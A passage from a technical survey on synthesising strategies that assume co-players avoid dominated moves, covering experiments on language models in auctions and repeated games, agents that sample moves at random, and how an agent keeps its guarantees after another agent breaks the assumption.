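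Telling the older models to identify and eliminate dominated bids raised the share of plans that mentioned dominance from zero to about a fifth, but did not detectably improve their bidding. Spelling out what happens if a bid wins or loses helped more, cutting the average error from $3.20 to $1.29. An ascending auction, in which the price rises steadily and each bidder only decides whether to stay in, also helped. Gemma's average underbid fell from $5.30 to $0.30. While the price is below the item's value, leaving earns nothing and staying until the price reaches that value cannot earn less, so the bidder does not have to compare many possible rival bids.

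Newer models hardly needed help to bid their true value. Bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from it by an average of $0.03. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the same rule to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, the average error rose to $8.70 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $2.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In many of its plans, Sonnet 5 wrongly treated the auction as a first-price auction and correctly derived the best bid for that format.

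A model can therefore understand dominance and still play a dominated strategy because it has misread the rules. The assume-admissible rule requires the co-player to avoid strategies that are dominated in the designer's game, and a co-player working from a different version of the game may not.

Even this auction leaves some doubt about the agents' objectives. A bidder's attitude to risk doesn't affect the best bid, but concern for the other bidders does. If a generous bidder is going to come second, a lower bid saves the winner money and costs the bidder nothing. (This argument is not in the paper.) The older models were more likely making a mistake than being generous, since their plans refer to profit and their bids closely match the amounts in the plans.

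### Misjudging an opponent is not playing a dominated strategy

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested how many steps of reasoning about the other player a model can follow. A level-0 player makes a fixed choice without considering anyone else. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. In one of their games, each player requests between 50 and 70 points and receives that amount. A player who requests exactly 2 fewer than the opponent also gets a bonus of 24 points, and one who requests exactly 1 fewer gets a bonus of 8. Level 0 requests 70, level 1 requests 68 and level 2 requests 66.

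Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B played four such games, whose correct answers required between one and ten steps. When the prompt described the opponent's level, Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct action in 41 to 54 per cent of trials, depending on the game, and the other models did so in 71 to 93 per cent. When Sonnet 4.6 was wrong, its individual best replies were sound, but it worked out the wrong number of them, usually one too few.

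These one-step errors are compatible with admissibility, though the following argument is not in the paper. At every depth tested, the correct action is the only best reply to the action one level below it. Every other action does worse against that opponent, so none can dominate the correct one. A model that stops a step early therefore still chooses an undominated action, although it has misjudged its opponent.

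The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even with the least random opponents, accuracy ranged from 81 to 91 per cent in the request game to less than 3 per cent in a bargaining game. This would concern a designer who relies on a co-player to predict the designer's agent, but the assume-admissible rule does not require such predictions.

Benchmarks from 2025, which tested older models, mostly used famous games. Zhang and Sarkar point out that the training data probably includes decades of published results for these games, so a correct answer may come from memory. They also cite work in which researchers changed a game's payoffs and models kept playing the textbook strategy. The same doubt applies to results from the prisoner's dilemma because it is so well known.

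### Cooperation in the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents. Nine frontier models played only scripted opponents, such as one that always defects and one that copies the model's previous move. The prompts gave the rules, the number of rounds and the history so far, and used neutral labels such as J and F for the moves.

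The models behaved similarly in coordination games, with success rates between 0.62 and 0.85, and in games that measure strategic depth, with scores between 0.54 and 0.90. The coordination results are little evidence about dominance, because neither option is dominated in most of those games, including matching pennies and the choice between two meeting places. A player can therefore coordinate badly without making a dominated move.

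Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. It also changed between generations, falling from 50.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, but rising from 8.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Size or tier matters too, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. A contractor that updates the model in its robots may therefore change how they treat other agents, even if their instructions stay the same.

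The most informative results for dominance come from the end of the game. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a player cares only about its own total. Defecting in the last round earns it 2 more points than cooperating if the opponent cooperates and 1 more if the opponent defects, and the opponent cannot respond in a later round. A strategy that cooperates in the last round after some history it can reach is therefore dominated by an otherwise identical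 one that defects there.

Cooperating in round 9, by contrast, can raise a player's total score. Against an opponent that copies the player's previous move, cooperating in round 9 and defecting in round 10 earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting in both rounds earns 5 + 1 = 6. A player who thinks it may be facing such an opponent has good reason to cooperate until the last round.

Gemini 3 Pro's late switch to defection is therefore what one would expect from a player that avoids dominated strategies and cares only about points. Defecting from the start, as GPT-5 Nano nearly always does, is also undominated, because no strategy earns more against an opponent whose moves don't depend on the history. Game theorists' frequent prediction of defection in every round requires eliminating dominated strategies repeatedly. Once both players know that nobody will cooperate in round 10, there is no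 reason to cooperate in round 9, then in round 8, and so on back to the start. The assume-admissible rule uses only the first step of this argument.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the cooperative choice in 57 per cent of its last rounds, which is dominated play if its objective was to maximise its own points. The figures come from 72 trials for Opus 4.6 and 61 for Gemini 3 Pro, and they pool ten games. In two of these, a shared-resource game and a crowded-bar game, the cooperative choice is not always the worse one. But those two games can explain only a small part of the 57 per cent, because most of the others have the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, and the prisoner's dilemmas had the most scripted opponents.

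The argument also depends on the player knowing which round is the last, because cooperating now can still benefit a player who may face another round. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models kept cooperating at rates of about 0.9 through the fifteenth and final round. But the prompts had not told them when the game would end, and a corrected version of the paper withdrew the comparison with the prediction of constant defection.

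### A mistake or a different objective

Claude Opus 4.6 may have missed that the last round is special, or it may have recognised this and given weight to fairness. Affonso finds references to fairness in its written reasoning but does not rule out the first, simpler explanation. Affonso mentions no instruction to maximise points and did not run the planned versions with explicit goals at scale.

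Last-round cooperation can be reasonable even if the player gives only a small weight to the other player's points. To see this with a calculation that is not in the paper, suppose the player adds λ times the other player's points to its own.

| Last round | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other cooperates | 3 + 3λ | 5 | λ > 2/3 |
| Other defects | 5λ | 1 + λ | λ > 1/4 |

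Cooperation is undominated for any λ above 1/4, and defection is dominated for any λ above 2/3. But this kind of generosity does not match how Opus 4.6 played. A generous player with λ between 1/4 and 2/3 would rather cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, whereas Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and only 4.5 per cent of the time after its opponent had defected.

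A dislike of unequal results fits better. If the player subtracts β for every point by which it finishes the round ahead, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β, so cooperating is better when β exceeds 2/5. Against a defector it still prefers to defect, because cooperating would leave it with nothing and five points behind. With β above 2/5, neither move is dominated, and the best choice depends on what the player expects the other to do. Whether the model's behaviour is a mistake therefore depends on its objective, which we can't determine from its moves alone.

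In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to jointly estimate what an agent values and how well it pursues those values. Their model gives weights to the agent's own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. It also estimates how much the agent discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how consistently it picks its best option, and how often it repeats itself or chooses for no reason. They fitted the model to the choices that language models, instructed with 24 different sets of priorities, made in three social dilemmas.

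A model fitted to choices in one dilemma had some success at predicting choices in the others, but the preferences that Abels and colleagues measured with 15 standard economic tasks did not consistently predict those choices. An engineer who wants to know a co-player's objective would therefore probably do better to observe it in games similar to the one of interest than to rely on such tasks. The fitted model's estimates of that objective depend on assumptions about how the agent expects its partner to behave. They are also weights in a formula, which someone would have to convert into the win/lose objective that the synthesis algorithm needs.

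Prompting a model with an objective does not necessarily make it pursue that objective. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents with selfish personas cooperated in at least 88 per cent of final rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when they could exchange numerical messages, but in only 18 per cent when they could exchange messages in ordinary language. If the agents knew it was the last round, cooperation was a dominated choice for a selfish player, whatever the message format.

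Dominance also depends on which opponents are possible. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, had players write their strategies as texts that everyone could read. In each round, one player decided whether to split 60 points or keep them all, and a language model worked out what that player's text implied for that partner. Among nine strategies, always sharing was weakly dominated, and so was always keeping the points, because other players could read the text and refuse to share with its author.

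Both results are for a player's own payoff and for those nine strategies. As Glass notes, a strategy dominated in one pool for a player's own payoff may be undominated in a larger pool or for total welfare. The assume-admissible rule compares strategies against every opponent strategy the game graph allows. A tournament against a dozen scripted opponents can therefore make a strategy look dominated even though it would be the better choice against an untested opponent.

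### A rational co-player with an unexpected objective

An agent can pursue a different objective from the one in its instructions. Abels and colleagues found that the priorities they inferred from the models' play broadly agreed with those they had prescribed, but diverged in places, depending on the model and the game. The trolley game from the section on the assume-admissible rule shows how damaging such a difference can be. The derivations that follow are not in the papers.

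The pharmacy robot, player 1, has a proof that the trolley will go back and forth forever. The proof assumes that the objective of the ward robot, player 2, is to have the trolley in the pharmacy infinitely often. If player 2's objective is actually to have the trolley at the bottom of the stairs, the graph and the moves stay the same, but player 2's values change.

| Where the trolley is | Player 2's value if it wants the trolley in the pharmacy | Player 2's value if it wants the trolley down the stairs |
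|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 0 | 0 |
| Ward | 0 | 1 |
| Stairs | −1 | 1 |

In the pharmacy, player 2 still has value 0 because player 1 could keep the trolley forever. On the ward, player 2 can now force a win by pushing the trolley down the stairs. If it returned the trolley, it would give up a certain win and depend on player 1 to send the trolley back. Returning it even once is therefore dominated, and pushing it down the stairs is player 2's only admissible move.

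Following its proof, player 1 sends the trolley to the ward at once. Player 2 pushes it down the stairs on the first visit, and player 1 can no longer win. Both robots have played admissible strategies, and the proof is valid, but it assumes that player 2 has a different objective. Player 1 could not have learned player 2's objective from the history, because player 2 had made no choices before that visit.

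With the correct objective, the algorithm would have output that the rule has no solution, because Player 1 fails if it ever sends the trolley out and also if it keeps the trolley forever. The hospital would at least have known that it needed a different arrangement, such as a gate at the top of the stairs.

A designer who is unsure which of two objectives player 2 has can ask for a strategy that works for both. Let Φ₂ and Φ₂′ describe the plays that can occur when player 2 avoids dominated strategies for the first and second objective, respectively. In the turn-based algorithm, the designer replaces Φ₂ with Φ₂ ∨ Φ₂′, so player 1 must succeed on plays of either kind. Adding a candidate objective never makes the problem easier. In the trolley game, adding the stairs as a second possibility leaves no solution.

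Guessing that a co-player has a very ambitious objective is no safer, because that objective may be impossible in the game. If it is, all of the co-player's strategies lose and none dominates another, so the co-player can do anything without playing a dominated strategy. The same is true of a co-player whose objective every play satisfies. For example, the rule places no limits on what a cleaning agent might do if its orders are to clean a ward that no longer exists.

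### What nobody has tested yet

No published experiment appears to test whether language models play admissible strategies in games on graphs. The closest work tests whether they can find winning strategies. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a model reads a specification in temporal logic and writes a circuit that should satisfy it whatever the environment does. If no circuit can do this, the model writes an environment strategy to prove it. A model checker, which examines every possible execution, then confirms the answer or returns a counterexample for the model to use in a second or third attempt.

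GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of 1,586 competition problems in this way, compared with 1,297 for the best conventional tool. With no reasoning tokens and no feedback from the checker, GPT-5.5 solved only 123. An agent that has to act quickly may therefore perform much worse than the same model with time to reason.

More than half of the problems that GPT-5.5 solved at the first attempt had no winning strategy for the system. Admissibility matters most in these cases, but the benchmark requires only a proof that no such strategy exists, not a strategy that does as well as possible. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) similarly has a language model propose strategies for multi-agent systems and a verifier check whether they win. It uses "admissible" to mean permitted by its logic, not undominated.

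A direct test would not be hard to build. An experimenter could give a model the ward robot's part in the trolley game, with the objective of getting the trolley back to the pharmacy infinitely often, and check what it does after many different histories. These should include unusual ones, such as a history in which the pharmacy robot has kept the trolley for a thousand rounds. The experimenter could then change the objective to getting the trolley down the stairs. A model that kept returning the trolley would be playing a dominated strategy for the new objective, though quite possibly an undominated one for some objective of its own.

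## Agents that act at random or make occasional mistakes

A language model in the ward robot's place might return the trolley 99 times out of 100 and push it down the stairs the other time. Trained agents often behave like this because they draw their moves at random instead of always taking the one that looks best. They often use the exponential scoring rule of the learning models, also called the softmax or logit rule, which is one of the two main examples in Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014), *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*. An exponential is never zero, so even a very bad move keeps some probability. A language model that samples its output chooses each word in the same way, unless its operator cuts off the unlikely ones.

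### Sampling fails the test for single moves

Basset and colleagues proved that a mixed move is locally admissible only if all the pure moves in it are locally admissible and equivalent to one another. A policy that gives every move a positive probability is therefore locally admissible only in states where all the moves are equivalent. The ward robot fails this condition because pushing the trolley down the stairs is not equivalent to returning it. A cleaner that pushes the inner door 999 times in 1,000 and waits once also fails it.

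Sampling can be a mistake even where all the moves are equivalent. Suppose the cleaner's objective is to eventually settle in its charging bay for good, and nothing can keep it out. Leaving and staying are equivalent in any single round, because a cleaner that leaves can still settle later. But a cleaner that leaves with probability 1 per cent in every round never settles, so its strategy is dominated.

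More training does not solve this. Bravo and Mertikopoulos found that dominated strategies die out even if the players' observations of their payoffs are very noisy, and at roughly the same rate as without noise. But this means only that the probability of playing them tends to zero, and under the softmax rule it is still positive whenever training stops. Their other example, a rule with a quadratic penalty, can bring a probability to exactly zero. Taken literally, the assumption that co-players avoid dominated strategies is false for most agents that sample their moves. The hospital's proof may still hold in practice, depending on how the random moves affect play.

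### One throw at two windows

In some games, the sensible choice is to act at random. An example is the snowball game with two windows when the thrower has only one snowball. The table shows the probability of a hit.

| Thrower | Opponent stands left | Opponent stands right | Opponent tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws left | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Throws right | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

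A thrower who knows nothing about the opponent and wants the best worst-case chance should toss the coin, since any other strategy can do worse than 1/2. But in the almost-sure sense, only a 1 in the table counts as a win. The coin's row has no 1, and wouldn't have one however the opponent behaved. Throwing left wins against an opponent who stands on the left, so it dominates the coin. With unlimited snowballs the coin was admissible, because it was bound to hit eventually.

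A designer who assumes that the thrower avoids dominated strategies therefore assumes that it will not toss a coin, even though a game theorist would tell it to toss one. This problem is less serious than it sounds.

### Drawing one of several admissible strategies

Suppose a co-player chooses at random among admissible strategies τ₁, τ₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. A strategy that satisfies the assume-admissible rule in the almost-sure sense wins with probability 1 against each of them. Against the random choice, its probability of winning is

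p₁ · 1 + p₂ · 1 + … = 1.

The designer does not need to know the probabilities. For example, an agent that wins against a thrower who always throws left, and against one who always throws right, also wins against one who tosses a coin to choose. This argument and the error calculations below are not in the papers.

With several co-players, the draw selects a combination of strategies. The second clause of the rule covers every combination of admissible strategies, so the sum is still 1 even if the draws are correlated, for example because two cleaners from the same contractor share a random seed. But the draws must not depend on the agent's own coin tosses. A cleaner that could predict the delivery robot's coin in the dispensary could press the opposite button every time.

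For sure wins, the argument works if the co-player draws from finitely many strategies, but it can fail if there are infinitely many. Suppose a cleaner draws a number k with probability 1/2ᵏ, waits k rounds at the outer door and then pushes. Each of these strategies lets the delivery robot in, but the wait has no upper limit, so the play in which the cleaner waits forever still counts as possible.

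A cleaner that tosses a coin each round to decide whether to push or wait is in effect drawing its whole sequence of moves in advance. With probability 1 the sequence contains infinitely many pushes, and if the cleaner also pushes whenever it is at the inner door, the resulting strategy is admissible. The delivery robot therefore gets in with probability 1, although the coin-tossing strategy is dominated. For this result to hold, the probability of pushing must not shrink too fast, as with the templates for live moves.

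If a co-player draws its strategy at random and picks a dominated one with probability q, the agent still wins with probability at least 1 − q. If the co-player makes a new draw at every step, q can grow with the length of the play, which weakens this guarantee.

### Mistakes that cost time and mistakes that end the game

Suppose the delivery robot pushes in every round at the two doors, and the cleaner tries to do the same but misses each push with probability ε. Each door then takes 1/(1 − ε) rounds on average. If ε is 10 per cent, the two doors take an average of 2.2 rounds instead of 2, and even if ε is 90 per cent, they take only 20. A missed push at the inner door has the same effect as waiting, which is a dominated move there, but it leaves both robots where they were, so they can try again.

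In the trolley game a mistake can be permanent. If the ward robot pushes the trolley down the stairs with probability ε at each visit, the trolley survives n visits with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The table compares two cases. In the first, a ward robot makes this mistake independently at each visit. In the second, 1 per cent of a batch of robots are faulty and push the trolley down at the first opportunity, while the rest never do.

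| Visits to the ward | Trolley survives if 1 per cent of robots are faulty | Trolley survives if every robot has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.7% |
| no limit | 99% | 0 |

A test with one visit per robot cannot distinguish the two cases. The pharmacy robot's objective is to supply the ward infinitely often, so in the last column it fails with probability 1, even though its co-player acts correctly 99 per cent of the time.

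The same formula gives the hospital a usable bound over a limited period. Suppose that at each decision, whatever has happened before, the co-players follow admissible strategies with probability at least 1 − ε and may do anything otherwise. Then with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ they make no mistake in the first n decisions, and the proof covers the play up to that point. Anything the proof guarantees within those n decisions therefore happens with at least that probability, which is at least 1 − nε. If the proof guarantees that the agent reaches a history of value 1 by then, the bound also holds for the rest of the play, because the agent can win from there whatever the others do. The pharmacy robot never reaches such a history, so it faces a new risk at every visit.

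Long periods require very small error rates. For a 99 per cent chance of 10,000 safe visits, ε can be at most about one in a million. To show this by testing with 95 per cent confidence, the contractor would need about three million visits in a row without an accident.

An operator can reduce the error rate of a softmax policy by lowering its temperature, the number by which it divides the scores. Halving the temperature squares the odds. If returning the trolley was 99 times as likely as dropping it, it becomes 9,801 times as likely, and the chance of 100 safe visits rises from 37 to 99 per cent. But if the model misinterprets the rules and scores the stairs higher, lowering the temperature makes the accident more likely. If the game graph is available, the contractor can instead compute which moves are dominated and remove them before the model samples.

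If the ward robot keeps improving, the trolley can also survive forever with positive probability, provided the chances of a mistake have a finite sum. If the chance is 1/(n + 1)² at the nth visit, the trolley has a 50 per cent chance of never falling. If the chance is 1/(n + 1), the trolley eventually falls with probability 1. There is no reason to expect a model whose weights no longer change after deployment to make fewer mistakes over time.

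### When only the possible outcomes are known

An engineer may be willing to treat the other agents as random but unwilling to guess the probabilities. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond strong-cyclic*, study an agent that knows which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. In their example, somebody offers the agent money that it can use only to place one of two bets. Either bet can win, and the agent doesn't know which has the better odds. It should at least take the money and place a bet.

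Aminof and colleagues adapt the values 1, 0 and −1 to chance, so that 0 means a probability of success strictly between 0 and 1. A strategy is stochastic best-effort if it attains the best available value at every history it can reach. To find one, the engineer assigns made-up probabilities to the possible outcomes, such as equal ones, and uses a standard algorithm to maximise the chance of success under them. They proved that the resulting strategy, if it uses finite memory, is also best-effort under the real probabilities. If it succeeds with probability 1 under the made-up probabilities, it also does so under the real ones.

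The proof requires that the real probabilities never fall below some fixed positive number. In one counterexample, an agent keeps repeating an action that either succeeds or changes nothing. If the chance of success is always 1/3, the agent eventually succeeds with probability 1. If the chance starts at 1/3 and is divided by three after each failure, the agent's overall chance of success is only about 44 per cent (calculated here from the paper's numbers).

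Best effort is also a low standard. An action that succeeds 70 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time are both best-effort if neither can be made certain to succeed. But a best-effort strategy always exists, while a strategy with the highest chance of success may not. In another of their examples, an agent can place one bet after waiting as long as it likes. The chance of winning is 1/3 at once, 2/5 after one round, 3/7 after two, and so on towards 1/2. Waiting one more round is always slightly better, so no strategy has the highest chance of winning, but betting at any time is best-effort.

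Random co-players help an agent that needs something to happen once and hurt an agent that needs something never to happen, so this kind of assumption gives opposite results in the two hospital games. If each of the cleaner's moves always has at least some fixed positive probability, the delivery robot gets through both doors with probability 1 by pushing, and nobody has to know what the cleaner wants. If the same holds for the ward robot, the trolley is certain to fall eventually unless the pharmacy robot stops sending it, and the pharmacy robot has no chance of achieving its objective.

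The 2022 paper defines best effort by the values of histories. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Best-Effort Strategies for Borel Goals*, start from dominance instead. One strategy dominates another if its probability of success is at least as high whatever the unknown probabilities are, and higher for some of them. They proved that a strategy is undominated exactly when it passes two tests at every history it can reach:

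1. If some strategy succeeds with probability 1 whatever the unknown probabilities are, this one does too.
2. If some strategy has a chance of success for at least some values of the unknown probabilities, this one does too.

These are closely related to Faella's tests for two-player games. A strategy with a 70 per cent chance of success can fail to dominate one with a 10 per cent chance, because those figures hold for only one choice of the unknown probabilities. The proof finds a sequence of events after which the weaker strategy is almost certain to succeed, then sets the probabilities so that this sequence is likely enough to give the weaker strategy the better chance overall.

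Aminof and colleagues showed that an undominated strategy exists for every Borel goal, a class much wider than the omega-regular objectives. Computing one for a goal in linear temporal logic is 2EXPTIME-complete, no harder than finding the best strategy when the probabilities are known. They mention a version with several players only as possible future work. Their theory treats everything outside the agent as chance, so it cannot use the fact that a ward robot usually tries to keep the trolley off the stairs.

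### When the error rate lies within known limits

An engineer who has watched the ward robot for a month may know that its error rate is between 0.1 and 1 per cent. The chance of 100 safe visits is then between 37 and 90 per cent. The three values used by Aminof and colleagues are too coarse to express this range, and their characterisation relies on the assumption that probabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

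*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) works with limits of this kind. A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent chooses actions, chance determines the next state with known probabilities, and the agent collects rewards. In a robust Markov decision process, the probabilities can be anything within a given set. The usual aim is a policy with the highest expected reward under the worst probabilities in that set.

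Several policies can tie for the best worst case but differ a great deal in other cases. In the paper's small example, one action leads to a rewarding state with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0 and both actions earn nothing, so the usual method ranks them equally. For every other value of ξ, the second action is better. Abate and colleagues therefore look for a policy that has the best worst case and that no other policy dominates. They proved that such a policy always exists if the probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in the other states.

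Their algorithm first finds all the policies with the highest worst-case expected reward. If there are several, it keeps those that do best under the most favourable probabilities. If there is still a tie, it compares how quickly the expected reward rises as the probabilities move away from the worst case, and then how quickly the reward falls as they move away from the best case.

They tested this on grids where an agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but sometimes slips and stays where it is. For each direction, the agent has two actions. One has a fixed probability of slipping, and the other has a probability that may be lower but is never higher. PRISM, a widely used analysis tool, returned policies that took the better action in 21 to 90 per cent of states, depending largely on which action the model file listed first. With the extra step for favourable probabilities,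 the figure was 100 per cent in every test. The step added about 11 per cent to the running time on grids with 10,000 states. The grids were designed to have a tie in every direction, so the tests don't show how often engineers will need the tie-breaker.

For the hospital, the method gives the best worst-case expectation over a range of error rates, and it also takes advantage of a ward robot that makes fewer errors than the worst case. But like the theory with unknown probabilities, it does not account for the ward robot's objective.

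### A guarantee of 99 per cent

The hospital might be content with a 99 per cent chance of delivery, which both versions of the assume-admissible rule count as a failure.

Related work on synthesis does allow for uncertainty. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* describes beyond worst-case synthesis, in which the designer has a probability model of how the opponent is expected to play. The agent must do well on average against that model and still reach an acceptable minimum if the opponent plays differently. *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (2016) illustrates such combinations with a commuter who wants a short average journey to work and a limit on the longest one. The probability model replaces the opponent's objective, so the designer needs data on the opponent's behaviour instead of knowledge of its aims.

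A threshold version of the assume-admissible rule would count it as a win whenever the objective holds with probability at least p, for some chosen number p. The following consequences are not in the papers but follow directly from the definitions. With p = 0.99, the player behind the hill who runs with probability 0.01 in each round wins against every opponent, so running at once no longer dominates this strategy. The argument about random draws still holds, because an average of probabilities that are all at least p is also at least p.

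However, the results can depend sharply on p. In the game with one snowball, a threshold of 0.5 makes the fair coin the only admissible strategy, because nothing else reaches 0.5 against every opponent. With a threshold of 0.6, the coin doesn't reach the threshold against any opponent and is dominated again. The designer could avoid thresholds by comparing the probabilities directly, as Aminof and colleagues do. But then every way of throwing is undominated, from always left to always right, so assuming that the thrower avoids dominated strategies doesn't rule out any of them.

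The algorithm would also have to change, because Basset and colleagues' method relies on a mixed move never being better than the pure moves in it, which is no longer true with thresholds. A strategy that wins with probability 0.5 may flip a coin, then win for certain after heads and lose for certain after tails. With a threshold of 0.5, flipping the coin is better than always making either move. An algorithm for thresholds could not simply delete dominated moves state by state, because whether a risky move is acceptable depends on how much risk the strategy takes elsewhere.

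## What an agent can still guarantee after another breaks the assumption

A pharmacy robot whose strategy satisfies the assume-admissible rule sends the trolley to the ward, and the ward robot, playing a dominated strategy, pushes it down the stairs. The rule's second clause guarantees success only against co-players that avoid dominated strategies, so the pharmacy robot is no longer guaranteed to succeed. The first clause still holds because it requires only that the pharmacy robot's own strategy be admissible, which does not depend on what the ward robot does.

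After a breach, the agent therefore keeps the guarantees of any admissible strategy. It wins from every history of value 1, whatever its co-players do next. It never gives up a winnable position by its own choice, and no other strategy dominates its own. It loses the guarantee of winning from histories of value 0, which relied on its co-players acting in their own interest.

How much this guarantee helps depends on the agent's value after the breach. Once the trolley has fallen, the pharmacy robot's value is −1 and it can no longer achieve its objective. In the almost-sure version of the game with two doors, a cleaner that waits at the inner door makes a dominated move, but the delivery robot's value stays at 0 and the robot may still get in by pushing. Once both robots are in the dispensary, the delivery robot's value is 1 and the cleaner can no longer stop it. A breach can even help the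 agent. In a two-player turn-based game where one player succeeds exactly when the other fails, in every position one of the two can force its objective, so if the other player gives up a certain win, the agent gains one.

The objective in the turn-based algorithm has the same consequence. In their proof that the algorithm is correct, Brenguier and colleagues rewrite Ωᵢ in a form equivalent to

Ωᵢ = G(Eᵢ) ∧ Mᵢ ∧ [((Mⱼ for every co-player j) → φᵢ) ∨ (F ¬Eⱼ for some co-player j)].

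F ¬Eⱼ means that player j at some point makes a move that lowers its own value. After such a move, the bracketed formula is true for the rest of the play, so only G(Eᵢ) ∧ Mᵢ remains, which is Φᵢ, the condition that player i plays consistently with an admissible strategy. The flag stops checking G(Eᵢ) at this point, so the designer should switch to a best-effort strategy. One such move by a single co-player releases player i from having to win, even if the other co-players never make one.

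### Breaches that a monitor can and cannot detect

An agent must detect a breach before it can change its plan in response. In a turn-based game, value-lowering moves are easy to detect because the algorithm has already computed them all. A monitor needs only a list of these moves to report a breach in the same round.

The other part of the condition, Mⱼ, depends only on what happens in the long run. If a co-player has made no value-lowering move so far, some admissible strategy would have produced the same moves, so no finite history can prove that the co-player is violating Mⱼ.

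For example, a pharmacy robot that keeps the trolley forever behaves the same for the first million rounds as one that sends it out after that, although only the first is playing a dominated strategy. Suppose the ward robot's objective were to have the trolley on the ward infinitely often. Returning the trolley every time would still be a strategy that satisfies the rule, but the ward robot would fail if the pharmacy robot kept the trolley forever, and a monitor could not have detected the violation in any round.

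When agents move at the same time, a dominated move can go unnoticed. The inner door opens only if the delivery robot and the cleaner both push it. If the delivery robot pushes and the door stays shut, the cleaner must have waited. But if the delivery robot waits, the door stays shut whatever the cleaner does, so the sequence of states does not show whether the cleaner pushed. A sensor that records each push would show this.

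If the log contains no alarms, the co-player has therefore made no detectable mistake, but it may still be playing an inadmissible strategy.

*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) replaces the monitor's yes-or-no verdict with an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely an event is to keep recurring. If the gaps between occurrences have a fixed upper limit, which the monitor need not know, the estimate tends to 1 when the event recurs forever and to 0 when it stops. The limit may also grow over time, provided the growth is slower than exponential. But an admissible co-player can exceed any such limit, because it may wait for any finite time.

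In an example from Krishna and colleagues, a vacuum cleaning robot must visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door opens infinitely often. Under the usual reading of this, the robot may stop cleaning altogether if one door stays shut, or may block a door itself. Krishna and colleagues compute a strategy in advance for each possible set of working doors. Each strategy visits as many rooms as possible if only those doors keep opening, and leaves all the doors free to open. At every step, the robot picks one of these strategies at random, with probabilities based on the monitors' estimates.

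The robot provably settles, with probability 1, on the best strategy for the doors that actually keep opening. The proof assumes that the robot's movements don't affect which doors these are, as long as it blocks none of them. That is reasonable for doors on a timer, but not for a co-player that reacts to the robot. Computing the strategies takes time exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees, whereas directly combining earlier methods takes doubly exponential time. On the benchmarks, the robot's choice settled within a few hundred steps.

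Every precomputed strategy must keep the robot in the region from which it can still meet the original specification. A wrong estimate therefore delays the robot but does not prevent it from meeting the specification. A similar restriction can protect an agent that relies on the assume-admissible rule.

### Putting safety first

After a breach, admissibility alone can require very little of an agent. If the device driver in the scheduling example requests both tasks in round 1 and again in round 3, the scheduler can no longer meet its specification. Brenguier and colleagues' strategy then lets it "behave arbitrarily", so it may refuse to run anything ever again, as in the contract with threats. A single premature request is enough to trigger this refusal, though a harmless delay is not.

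Bloem and colleagues describe a similar problem with a flight control system that works correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When one plane too many arrives, the specification no longer requires anything, so a synthesised controller might stop serving planes altogether. It would be much better to respond a little more slowly or turn the extra plane away. But a single win/lose objective doesn't distinguish between failures, so the designer has to specify which parts of the objective matter most.

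One way to do this is to split the agent's objective into a safety part S and a remainder ψ. The design below is for turn-based games and is not in the papers.

1. Compute W, the set of states from which the agent can force S whatever the others do.
2. Delete every move of the agent that leaves W.
3. Using only the remaining moves, find a strategy that achieves ψ against all admissible strategies of the co-players.

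If the game starts in W, the agent satisfies S on every play, even if all the other agents work together against it. The other agents cannot move the game out of W, because the agent could not force S from a state where they could do so.

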